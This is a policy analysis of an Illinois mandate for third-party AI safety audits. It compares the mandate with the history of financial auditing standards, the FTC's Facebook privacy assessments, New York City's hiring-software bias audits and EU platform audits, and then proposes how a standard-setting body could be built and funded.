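The first requirement reversed the Institute's concession on skipped checks. William Werntz, the SEC's chief accountant, explained why in a speech to the Institute that September, *Progress in Accounting* (Werntz, 1941). He feared that unless auditors disclosed every omission, there would be an "almost subterranean enlargement" of the areas in which they ignored normal procedures.

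The SEC also explained the new phrase. Normal procedures were those that skilled accountants ordinarily used, together with those prescribed by bodies such as accounting societies and government agencies. Following generally accepted standards meant having properly trained people apply these procedures competently. Werntz said more simply in his speech that an audit had to be at least equal to what the auditor's "fellow auditors would consider essential".

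This is very close to what critics of the Illinois clause fear. A public authority required auditors to meet a standard, then defined the standard largely by what auditors did. Werntz denied that this would lower the quality of audits, because auditors also had to use every procedure they thought necessary. But that safeguard does little if the whole profession fails to see that a procedure is necessary, as it had with stocktaking.

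#### "Undefined and indefinable"

The Institute's auditing committee objected on 14 February. It argued that no auditor could state as fact that an audit had met an "undefined and indefinable" standard, and asked the SEC to let auditors add the words "In our opinion". Werntz refused a week later, replying that people who offered their services as expert auditors should be able to make a positive statement about their own work.

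The committee gave in and sent its members wording without the qualification, and auditors soon began signing a statement that the committee believed nobody could verify.

NetChoice made much the same complaint about Illinois 85 years later. The accountants' experience suggests that the complaint can be correct without making audits impossible. Without the definition, a reader in 1941 could not tell precisely what auditors were promising in the new sentence of their report, but auditors could still work because they already knew how to audit accounts.

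#### How the committee filled the gap

In March 1941, the committee began to give the phrase a meaning. It treated the SEC's explanation as a definition and developed a distinction that the SEC had drawn in their discussions. Procedures are the particular steps an auditor takes, while standards are the principles that determine what kind of evidence the auditor needs and how much.

The committee gave the example of inventory pricing, where the standard requires the auditor to get reasonable evidence that the company valued its inventory on an accepted basis. The auditor might use purchase invoices, published prices or what the goods later sold for.

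The committee also drew on what firms were already doing. When a member asked what written statements auditors should obtain from their clients, a subcommittee collected the practices of 52 firms. It found that only a small number of firms used the most comprehensive statements, though these firms handled a substantial share of all audit work. It published a summary that others could copy but declined to write a standard form, because circumstances varied too much.

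The critics expect audit firms' private manuals to become the accepted rules for AI in roughly this way. But the accountants' process was fairly open, because any accountant could read the summary and see which practices were common and which were unusual.

### What the SEC kept for itself

The SEC left auditing methods mostly to the profession, but it made its own rules on auditors' independence. An auditor was disqualified for having any substantial interest in the client or serving as its director, officer or employee. The SEC then interpreted these rules case by case.

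In one case, it rejected an audit because an employee of the audit firm was also the client's main financial officer. In another, it found that an auditor was not independent partly because he, a partner and their wives owned shares in the client worth between 1.5 and 9 per cent of their combined personal wealth.

Illinois did not define "financial interest" or expressly authorize any official to issue rulings like these. In 1941, an accountant could write to the SEC's chief accountant, but a developer wondering whether a consulting alliance disqualifies its preferred auditor has nobody to ask for a binding answer.

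In one such inquiry, in March 1941, Werntz considered a company that had promised to cover its auditors' losses from any claims over their work, unless they had acted wilfully. He concluded that the auditors were not independent, because the promise removed or greatly weakened "one of the major stimuli" to careful and unbiased work. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers broadly similar protection against claims arising from a catastrophe. This protection would come from the law instead of the client, so verifiers wouldn't owe the developer anything for it, but it would weaken the same incentive to be careful.

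### Nine standards in 1948

Poor auditing persisted despite the new procedures and the SEC's rule. The American Institute of Accountants' *Review of Auditing Standards and Procedures* (December 1946) summarized "horrible examples" for members, based on criticisms the Institute had received about audits.

The auditing committee published its attempt at a written code, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Tentative statement of auditing standards* (1947), in October 1947. Members approved its main points at their annual meeting in Chicago on 21 September 1948 and resolved that the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in an audit report would refer to those points from then on. The minutes are in the American Institute of Accountants' *Officers and committees* (1948).

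There were nine standards:

| Group | What the standards required |
|---|---|
| General | Adequate training and proficiency; an independent attitude; due professional care |
| Field work | Planning and supervision; a study of the client's internal controls; enough competent evidence to support an opinion |
| Reporting | A statement on whether the accounts follow accepted accounting principles; a statement on whether the company applied them consistently; adequate disclosure unless the report says otherwise |

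The SEC cited the standards in February 1941, seven years and seven months before the profession wrote them. The SEC's chief accountant, by then Earle King, and a representative of the New York Stock Exchange attended the meeting as guests, but only the accountants voted.

The standards were also much less specific than their name suggests. They required enough evidence but didn't say how many debtors an auditor should write to or how much stock to count, because the committee thought conditions varied too widely for an "all-purpose" programme of checks. A similar code for AI safety might take only a few months to write, because almost nobody would object to competence, independence and sufficient evidence. But it would leave open whether a written record is enough to prove that a test took place. Illinois auditors will have to answer questions of that kind.

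### How long the first text lasted

The profession added a tenth standard and supplemented the code with detailed statements, issuing 54 between 1939 and 1972. Government auditors learned from these statements too. A 1970 training outline from the GAO, the audit office of Congress, covers the one on auditors' responsibilities. By then, the phrase that had troubled the committee in 1941 was in routine use.

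Accountants had little competition in writing auditing standards for most of this period. Robertson and Alderman (1981), in *Comparative Auditing Standards*, credit the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, with breaking the AICPA's monopoly on written standards.

The AICPA kept the explicit list of standards in its rulebook until 2012, 64 years after the Chicago vote. That supports the worry that first drafts become hard to change, but a text can also last because it is sound or vague. A requirement to plan the work and collect enough evidence doesn't go out of date. The detailed procedures, which are closer to what people worry about with early AI audit methods, changed far more often.

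### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Enron, a large energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also earning large consulting fees from Enron. Global Crossing, a telecommunications company, failed soon afterwards, and several other prominent companies had to correct their reported earnings.

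Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which took the power to set standards for public-company audits away from the profession. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, lists the board's duties as registering audit firms, establishing or adopting auditing standards, inspecting firms' work, and investigating and punishing misconduct. The SEC approves the board's rules, standards and budget.

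Enron's collapse mainly showed that self-regulation had not kept auditors independent or caught bad work early enough. It is weaker evidence against the profession's standards, because a firm that depends on a client's consulting fees can fail to challenge the client's accounts under any standards. Most of the duties Congress gave the PCAOB concern the people who do audits, and Congress also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Illinois lacks most of what Congress added after Enron, since it has no inspections, no discipline for auditors and no express ban on consulting.

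#### What the new board kept

The PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards as interim rules and replaced them gradually, instead of writing a complete new set. This was sensible, because auditors had to sign thousands of opinions the following year and needed rules to follow. But the replacement has taken a long time, and the board still keeps two of the AICPA's old attestation texts in 2026.

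The first standard that the board wrote itself changed the wording of audit reports. *SEC Approves the Death of* (2004), a post on a website for securities lawyers, reported that audit reports issued from 24 May 2004 would have to cite the standards of the PCAOB instead of generally accepted auditing standards. Illinois legislators chose the older phrase, which auditors of listed companies had stopped using 22 years earlier, when a public body took responsibility for the standards. Accountants still use it for audits of private companies.

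This part of the history should worry anyone who plans to let practitioners write the first rules for AI audits and have a public body replace those rules later. The public body can take over the authority to write standards in a day, but it may take decades to replace the standards practitioners have already written.

### The internal-control audit

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also created a new kind of audit, and Illinois requires something similar. Auditors had long studied a company's internal controls, as the SEC's 1941 rule and the 1948 standards required, but only to decide how much testing to do. The Act required management to assess whether the controls over financial reporting worked, and the auditor to give an opinion on them too.

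Suppose a company has a control that requires a second manager to approve any payment above $100,000. The auditor first asks whether the control would prevent a serious error if staff followed it. The auditor then picks some of these payments and follows each from the invoice to the accounts, checking that the second manager approved it. If the control has a gap that could reasonably let a material error into the accounts, the auditor reports a "material weakness", even if no error has occurred.

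The main advantage of auditing a company's controls is that it should reveal weaknesses that could cause problems later, even if the company has been lucky so far. An ordinary audit of accounts can give such a company a good result. Auditing controls would be valuable in AI safety, where a developer with a poor release process could go years without a disaster.

#### Two standards in three years

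The PCAOB issued its first standard for this work in 2004, two years after the law created the requirement. Companies complained that auditors tested far too many minor controls and charged heavily for it. In 2007, the board replaced the standard with a shorter one that required auditors to start with the risks most likely to cause a serious error in the accounts and concentrate on the controls that addressed them.

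The first version of a standard can therefore be replaced quickly. The most obvious difference from the 1948 code is that a body with clear authority was responsible for the text and could issue a new one. Companies also had a strong reason to ask for the change, because they were paying for the extra testing. AI developers might push just as hard against an expensive standard, but they would have no such reason to complain about one that was too lenient, and the public would find it hard to see the problem.

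The case also shows that writing a standard before audits begin does not prevent expensive mistakes. The board had a standard ready for the first internal-control audits but had to replace it within three years, after firms had used it on real companies.

#### What Illinois took from this model

The Illinois Act also requires the auditor to assess internal controls, but it doesn't require management to assess them first, and it has no equivalent of a material weakness. Companies assess their financial controls against a recognised framework that describes good controls. No such framework exists for deciding when to release a dangerous model, so each auditor would have to choose a benchmark.

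Several organisations that responded to the NTIA wanted to copy the financial model more fully. Under proposals that the NTIA drew from their comments, public companies working on AI would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and auditors would attest to the assessment. An oversight board similar to the PCAOB would train auditors, check their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Illinois adopted a version of the audit without the board.

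### The dispute over international standards

Many countries base their auditing standards on those of an international board that developed within the accountants' global federation. Regulators worried that practising auditors had too much influence over the board, because they held many of its seats and the federation helped choose its members.

In 2020 the Monitoring Group, made up of international regulators and bodies such as the World Bank, recommended fewer practising auditors on the board, more members from outside the profession, and a selection process that the federation did not control. The profession usually answers that people who do audits know best which rules will work in practice. The reforms partly allow for this by keeping some seats for practitioners.

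The dispute began long after Enron had discredited self-regulation in the United States, which suggests that it is hard to reduce a profession's influence over rules it has always written. Nobody holds such seats in AI auditing yet.

### Whether the accountants did a good job

When Congress acted in the 1930s, accountants had trained people, published guidance and a standard report. But using their customary methods, they missed an enormous fraud in 1938, and in 1941 their own committee told the SEC that nobody could define the standard they were supposed to meet. An article in Accounting Today claims that accountants "had the methodology ready" when Congress acted, which is at best half true.

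The profession has a better case on speed and practical knowledge. Within five months it agreed that auditors should attend stocktaking and contact debtors, while the SEC took more than two years to change its rules. The SEC never wrote its own version of those two procedures. Werntz said only that an accountant who omitted them would face "a very heavy burden of proof". A government lawyer starting from scratch in 1939 would probably have written less workable rules. Ingalls, in *Developing and Implementing Higher Professional Standards in Accounting*, also credits the profession with raising standards of ethics, education and admission.

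The overall result seems reasonably good. The NTIA considers the current arrangement, in which private bodies lead and regulators oversee them, "relatively effective", while noting that it has critics. PwC told the agency that financial reporting was the "gold standard" for AI policy to follow, though PwC would earn fees from any resulting audits.

The United States never had a public body write the rules from the start, so it is difficult to say whether one would have done better. Auditors started counting stock after a fraud, began disclosing omissions because the SEC insisted, and accepted inspections after Enron. Each of these improvements followed pressure from outside the profession, and the accountants' expertise was most useful once that pressure existed.

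### Where the comparison with AI fails

When the SEC referred to what skilled accountants ordinarily did, accountants already had an established practice. The United States had about 17,000 certified public accountants, according to TIME, and they had been auditing companies for decades. No one has an ordinary practice for auditing AI safety frameworks, so the same phrase in Illinois leaves much more for the first auditors to invent.

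Accountants in 1941 also belonged to a single profession, with a national body that could vote on a code and bind its members. AI auditing may be split between accounting firms and technical evaluators, and neither group can adopt rules on the other's behalf. This makes it less likely that accountants alone will write the rules, but it could also mean that nobody writes them, since the two groups have no joint meeting where they could adopt a common text.

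Financial auditors also had far more clients. In the 1940s they worked for thousands of companies, so a bad method would fail somewhere fairly soon and others could learn from it. With about five frontier developers, a weak audit method could survive for years without a visible failure. Accountants could learn from McKesson & Robbins because the losses were mostly money, but the first failure of an AI audit might be far worse than a bankruptcy.

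The SEC's role is the difference that Illinois could most easily address. The SEC could tell auditors what their reports had to contain, rule on whether they were independent, and answer the profession's objections within a week. The accountants wrote the standards themselves, knowing that the SEC would read the results. The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer over a missing or inadequate audit, but has no comparable working relationship with the people who will decide how the audits are done.

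## What happened when other technology audits were required without settled standards

Since 2012, authorities in Washington, New York City and Brussels have required companies to pay for outside audits of technology that few auditors had examined before. These audits resemble the Illinois audit more closely than early financial audits do, because the companies knew far more about their systems than the auditors did.

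Missing standards caused less of the trouble than critics of the Illinois clause might expect. Facebook's auditor had professional standards, and accountants had already written detailed privacy criteria. New York City published a formula for the required audits before it began enforcing its law. But Facebook could choose its own criteria instead, and New York employers could largely decide whether the law applied to them.

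### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The settlement, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and to have an independent outsider assess it every two years for 20 years.

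FTC officials expected these assessments to be demanding, according to statements from the time collected in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018). David Vladeck, then the agency's head of consumer protection, said auditors would make sure Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, kept the commitments in their privacy policies. Another official thought an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

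#### Criteria chosen by the company

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald. In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2015), PwC examined a statement by Facebook's management that the company had a privacy programme and that its controls worked, "based on Company-specific criteria". PwC did not give an opinion on whether Facebook protected users' privacy by some outside measure. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

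This was the kind of attestation engagement that accountants could offer in Illinois. According to Gray, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the assessors said they followed the AICPA's attestation standards and the international equivalents. The assessments are therefore a real test of the claim that accountants' existing standards are enough.

Gray thinks they failed it. Her main complaint is that an assessment built on management's assertions can become circular, with managers asserting that their programme is reasonable and the auditor certifying it on that basis. One security expert she quotes compares this type of certification to a high jump "over a bar of their own design". Gray adds that most FTC privacy cases concern problems a company overlooked or didn't adequately disclose, and that an auditor who starts from what managers say will rarely find them.

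Some of Gray's best examples come from Google's assessment, which covered seven points, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The auditor confirmed, among other things, that a privacy policy existed and that some employees had received training. The auditor said it had tested every control, but in accounting a "test" can consist of asking an employee a question.

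Gray is a little too hard on attestation itself. It requires accountants to gather evidence for an assertion, and she accepts that a well-designed and detailed enough attestation would look very much like an audit. The bigger problem was that the companies' managers could sign such vague assertions.

The AICPA had published better criteria, the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles, which were detailed and gave examples of suitable controls. Facebook told the FTC that it used them as a benchmark, but Gray found little of them in the assertions that PwC examined.

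The FTC's orders required assessors to use procedures and standards that were "generally accepted". Because the AICPA only recommended its privacy principles, Gray concludes that an assessor could meet this requirement whether or not it used them. Illinois uses almost the same words, so even if somebody writes good criteria for AI safety before 2028, a developer can leave them out of its framework, and its auditor can still claim to have followed generally accepted auditing standards.

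#### What PwC's reports missed

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a survey app for Facebook that about 270,000 people used. They were told the data was for academic use. The app also collected data about their friends, who had not agreed to this. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook eventually estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

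EPIC, a privacy group that sued the FTC to obtain the assessments, compared the periods they covered with the dates of these events. Kogan collected the data during the period covered by PwC's 2015 report. Facebook learned of the transfer in late 2015, which fell within the period covered by PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017). In both reports, PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

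MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* points out that it is not known whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. If it did, PwC's second opinion is very hard to defend. If it didn't, better testing might still have uncovered the problem, but PwC would also have lacked information that any auditor would need.

The controls described in the reports suggest another explanation. According to EPIC, both reports stated that Facebook required outside developers to agree to its terms and policies before using certain data. PwC could have checked a sample of developers and found that all had agreed, even if some were breaking the terms. To catch Kogan, an auditor would have had to trace what data his app took and where it went. Gray says that maps of data flows are usually the key part of a privacy audit, but she found no sign of them in the published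 versions of the assessments.

An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by collecting outside testers' signed promises to isolate a dangerous model without checking whether the testers kept those promises.

#### What the FTC did with the reports

The FTC had the reports and noticed at least one gap. PwC had excluded "independently operated affiliates", companies that Facebook had bought but still ran separately. In June 2015, the agency asked Facebook to have PwC explain how far the assessment covered such acquisitions. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, explaining that Facebook was "our client" and had received the FTC's letter. It also offered to speak to the agency's staff.

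The FTC asked similar questions about the 2017 report. PwC replied that it had read Facebook's own explanation and found it consistent with the controls it had tested. EPIC says the FTC accepted such answers at face value. EPIC was suing the FTC at the time and had reason to judge it harshly, but the letters show that the FTC depended on the company for information about its own audit.

According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, PwC's first assessment, in 2013, was favourable but included a caveat about device makers. Five years later, the New York Times reported that some manufacturers could retrieve information about users' friends, even those who believed they had barred such sharing. Facebook maintained that its settlement allowed this because the manufacturers counted as service providers.

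So a regulator can receive audit reports and still learn little from them. Illinois officials will have even less information because they will receive only redacted copies. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

#### The stricter order of 2019

The FTC eventually changed its requirements for assessments. In a separate case in 2017, it accused Upromise of submitting assessments that were too narrow, and required the company to get FTC approval for the scope and design of future ones. In 2019, the FTC announced a new settlement with Facebook that included a $5 billion penalty and a redesigned assessment.

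The new assessor must rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on what management asserts. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead the assessor. According to an FTC fact sheet, Facebook must also give the assessor all relevant privacy information, and the privacy programme must cover WhatsApp and Instagram. These changes address most of the criticisms Gray had made a year earlier.

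The first results suggest that the stricter rules helped. The consulting firm Protiviti assessed the first six months under the new order and found significant "gaps and weaknesses", though it also credited Facebook with substantial investment in compliance (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*). PwC's earlier reports had been favourable, even though the programme was less developed then, by Facebook's own later account. But Facebook had changed its assessor as well as its programme, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the stricter rules.

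A court also pushed the FTC toward clearer orders by striking down one of its data security orders as "unenforceably vague". According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*, the agency then told its staff to look for ways to strengthen its orders, and later orders gave companies clearer instructions. A judge who had to apply Illinois's undefined phrases might also find them too vague.

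### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain software to screen or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it recommends 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women for an interview, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 divided by 0.50, or 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in federal discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can publish it and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply.

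New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection spent more than a year on detailed rules, held two rounds of public comment and twice delayed the start. The rules gave auditors a settled calculation to perform, which AI safety auditors lack. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules left other questions to the auditor or some future standard-setter, including how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

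#### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested the law about four months after enforcement began. The researchers trained 155 students to look for audit reports and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers, mostly ones that hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

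| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both a report and a notice. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the others, more than 95 per cent of the total, broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have decided that the law did not cover its software. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer broke the law or had no duty under it.

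The city's rules created much of this uncertainty. They cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

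#### The missing bad results

In the published reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. Auditors doubted that most hiring software in the city treats groups this evenly. Wright and colleagues report that people in the audit industry, interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, said many hiring tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall short of the rule. Several audit providers had clients that paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

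This evidence comes from auditors' recollections, and it doesn't show how many employers held results back. But employers had a strong incentive to do so. The maximum fine for one continuing violation was $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The city relied on complaints instead of searching for violators, and the researchers knew of no complaints by the time they published.

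Illinois has avoided part of this problem because a company can measure its revenue and the computing power it used for training far more objectively than how much software influenced a hiring decision. There will also be so few large developers that a missing report should be obvious. But developers still have an incentive to withhold a bad report. A developer facing lawsuits over a catastrophe might rather pay a $1 million penalty than publish an audit that describes its failures.

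The reports also left out some small groups. The city allowed auditors to exclude any group that made up less than 2 per cent of the data, because a ratio based on very few people can be misleading. Employers omitted 20 per cent of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. As a result, the audits revealed least about some of the people most exposed to discrimination.

Auditors had trouble getting data too. Most employers lease hiring software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings. The law put duties on employers but not on vendors. Illinois requires the developer to undergo the audit and give the auditor the necessary materials, so auditors there start with better access.

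#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes weaknesses in how the city handled complaints and reviewed the published audits.

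According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the city's staff checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's auditors later found 17 potential ones. If those figures are right, the number of violations found depended mostly on who was looking. Both reviewers worked for government and had the same published rules, so having a standard did not make their conclusions agree.

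The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which should improve enforcement. Auditors have been learning as well. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) studied audits done under the law while their audit firm, Eticas, was building software to automate them. They found problems with the required data, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself, and published their findings to help other cities and states write better laws. Eticas sells auditing services, so it benefits if more places adopt such laws, but the findings are still the kind of practical knowledge that supporters of early mandates hope for.

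### The European Union's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, comes closest to the Illinois clause. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the platform complied with its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

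The EU settled several matters that Illinois left open. Auditors have a right to access the company's data and premises and to question the company. They may not audit a platform if they sold it consulting services on the matters under audit during the previous year, and they may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row. Their opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and they must explain anything they couldn't audit. If the opinion isn't "positive", the platform has a month to report how it will act on the recommendations or justify not doing so.

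The European Commission then supplemented the Act with more detailed rules in a delegated regulation, published in February 2024, when the first platforms were already partway through their first year under the Act. The regulation requires reasonable assurance and a separate conclusion on each duty, so an auditor cannot hide a serious failure in a favourable overall opinion. This supports the mandate-first view, because the existing legal duty gave a public body a reason to produce rules quickly.

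But the Commission did not define what counts as meeting the hardest duties. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it identifies, and two auditors could easily disagree about what is effective. The regulation requires the platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor doesn't have to accept these benchmarks, but they are a convenient place to start. An auditor who adopts them uncritically would repeat the main mistake of the Facebook assessments.

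Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann, who reviewed the Act's audit provisions, also warned that traditional audit firms could impose their own standardised methods on the field and displace more ambitious ways of examining algorithms. Their concern is similar to the delegation argument against Illinois, except that in the EU the Commission can override the firms. It receives the audit reports, can investigate platforms itself, and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

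### The three cases compared

| | Facebook assessments | New York City hiring audits | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Privacy assessment every two years | Published bias audit every year | Audit of compliance with the Act every year |
| Source of criteria | Facebook | City rules, with no pass mark | The Act, with benchmarks supplied by the platform |
| Source of methods | Accountants' attestation standards | A city formula; auditors decided the rest | Commission rules; auditors choose the tests |
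| Who decides whether the duty applies | FTC, by its order | Largely the employer | The Commission, by designating platforms |
| Main weakness | Vague assertions and little testing of what happened to data | Employers could opt out or withhold bad results | No agreed measure of "effective" action against risks |
| Later change | Stricter order in 2019 | City accepted most recommendations from a state review | Detailed audit rules in 2024 |

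### How much to blame on missing standards

The main problem in Facebook's case was the criteria. Both Facebook and the FTC could have used the accountants' privacy principles, but nobody made them compulsory. Better auditing standards could also have helped, for example by requiring PwC to follow a sample of data to its destination. But they could not have forced Facebook to disclose Cambridge Analytica and would not have made the FTC ask harder questions.

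Hardly any of New York's main problems came from a lack of auditing standards. The formula was clear, and auditors could apply it. Employers avoided the audit by interpreting the law narrowly, some apparently refused to publish the results, and the city rarely checked. A more sophisticated bias test would not have fixed these problems. Missing standards matter more for the questions the city left to auditors, such as how much of a vendor's data to demand.

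New York also shows a limit of the standards-first position. The city consulted the public, wrote rules and postponed enforcement until they were ready, which is what critics want Illinois to do. But that process also produced the definition that let so many employers say they were exempt. If regulators take more time to fix a rule before the first audit, companies also have more time to get it narrowed.

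An auditing standard would therefore solve only part of the problem for Illinois. The state has avoided much of New York's trouble over scope and access, but the company writes the criteria, which was also the main weakness of the Facebook assessments.

### What learning between rounds shows

Supporters of early mandates can fairly say that each authority learned something it was unlikely to have learned in advance. FTC officials believed in 2011 that they had ordered rigorous audits. It took several reports and a scandal to show how little an accountant could do and still satisfy the order. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* traces the problem partly to the word "assessment", because an assessment can simply certify that a company meets a standard it set for itself. The FTC's experienced lawyers missed this, though a committee drafting standards in 2011 might have spotted it.

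However, the audit market did not produce the improvements, although the argument about demand predicts that it would. PwC gave favourable opinions in three successive rounds, and competition from other firms did not lead it to use a tougher method. The FTC changed the assessments by rewriting its order, and the Comptroller exposed New York's failures by repeating the city's work. Eticas is the best counterexample because it found problems through practice and published them, but it could only recommend that legislators fix them.

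Weak early audits also had a downside. Facebook could point to a clean report from a well-known firm, while outsiders had little way to check it because the FTC released only redacted versions. As late as 2018, an agency spokesman still said the audits worked. This closely resembles the "theater" NetChoice warned about in its testimony against the Illinois bill, though the FTC would have had even less information without the assessments.

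How quickly an authority can correct its first audit requirements therefore matters a great deal. The European Commission had the power to write audit rules and used it during the first audit year. The FTC could negotiate a new order with Facebook, but seven years passed between its two settlements. In Illinois, a correction would probably need a new statute. If the state took as long as the FTC did, it would not fix a weak audit format until about 2035.

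## What a workable standard-setting process would need

Illinois could keep its audit requirement and still supply most of what the Act leaves out. That would require a written standard, and someone would have to pay for it, test it on real companies, correct it and check that auditors follow it. Each step takes time or money, and most have opponents.

### A body whose text counts in law

The Illinois legislature could start by naming a standard-setter. It could do this with one sentence in an amendment, defining "generally accepted auditing standards" as those that a particular body has adopted for AI safety. Auditors would then know which rules applied, and a judge could measure their work against them. The body would also need the power to answer questions between editions of the standards, as the SEC's chief accountant did in the 1940s.

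Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" like the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The main drawback is the work of setting up and running such a body for only about five audits a year. Illinois could reduce that work by sharing a body with other states, or by giving the job to an existing agency with outside working groups, as California did for its designation criteria.

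The Illinois legislature has already decided who must be audited, so Illinois largely avoids the Business Software Alliance's complaint that California acted before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit.

### Three documents instead of one

The standard-setter should publish the criteria, the audit method and the auditor qualification rules separately, because they need different experts and go out of date at different speeds. A rule against auditors owning shares in a client could last for decades, while instructions for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack might be outdated when the next model is released. If one document covered everything, each change to a test could reopen the debate about auditor independence.

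The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already has separate standards for companies and for the bodies that certify them. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the company, and ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a supplement that adds AI-specific rules to an older standard for certification bodies.

Three separate documents require three consultations, and the texts can become inconsistent. A legislature might also finish the two easier documents and never write the criteria, which developers now largely write for themselves. Developers are the most likely to resist minimum criteria, since these would limit what they can leave out of their frameworks.

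### Limits on seats

People who sell audits and people who have to buy them should have seats on the body, but too few to control it. On a board of nine, for example, one accountant, one evaluator and two people from AI developers would hold four seats, and the other five members could adopt a standard over their objections. Manheim and colleagues, who proposed a permanent board for AI audit standards, point out that people harmed by AI systems are rarely represented in work on standards, so some of the five should speak for them.

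Such limits deprive the board of some practical knowledge, which is the accounting profession's usual argument for keeping its own seats. Non-voting working groups can supply much of that knowledge. Limits on seats also do little if members expect to work for a developer the following year. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles, and board members need a similar rule.

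### Money that neither side controls

A board funded by donations from developers or audit firms would have to worry about offending them. A compulsory levy on developers, with the amount set in law, would avoid this because they couldn't withhold money over a standard they disliked.

Paying for the audits themselves is harder. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund. Each large AI company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

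Five moderately demanding audits would cost about $5 million at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. One company's minimum contribution would cover that twice over. The proposal is weakest at the start, because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding.

Some developers would probably object to losing the right to choose their auditor. California's SB 813 doesn't go nearly as far, because it lets a designated auditor accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses.

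### What Gujarat's pollution audits showed

The best evidence that written rules are not enough comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits each plant in the experiment three times a year, measures pollutants and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

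The pollution limits were numerical, and auditors had standard procedures for measuring against them, so criteria and a method both existed. Qualification rules required each audit team to have four people with suitable degrees and to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

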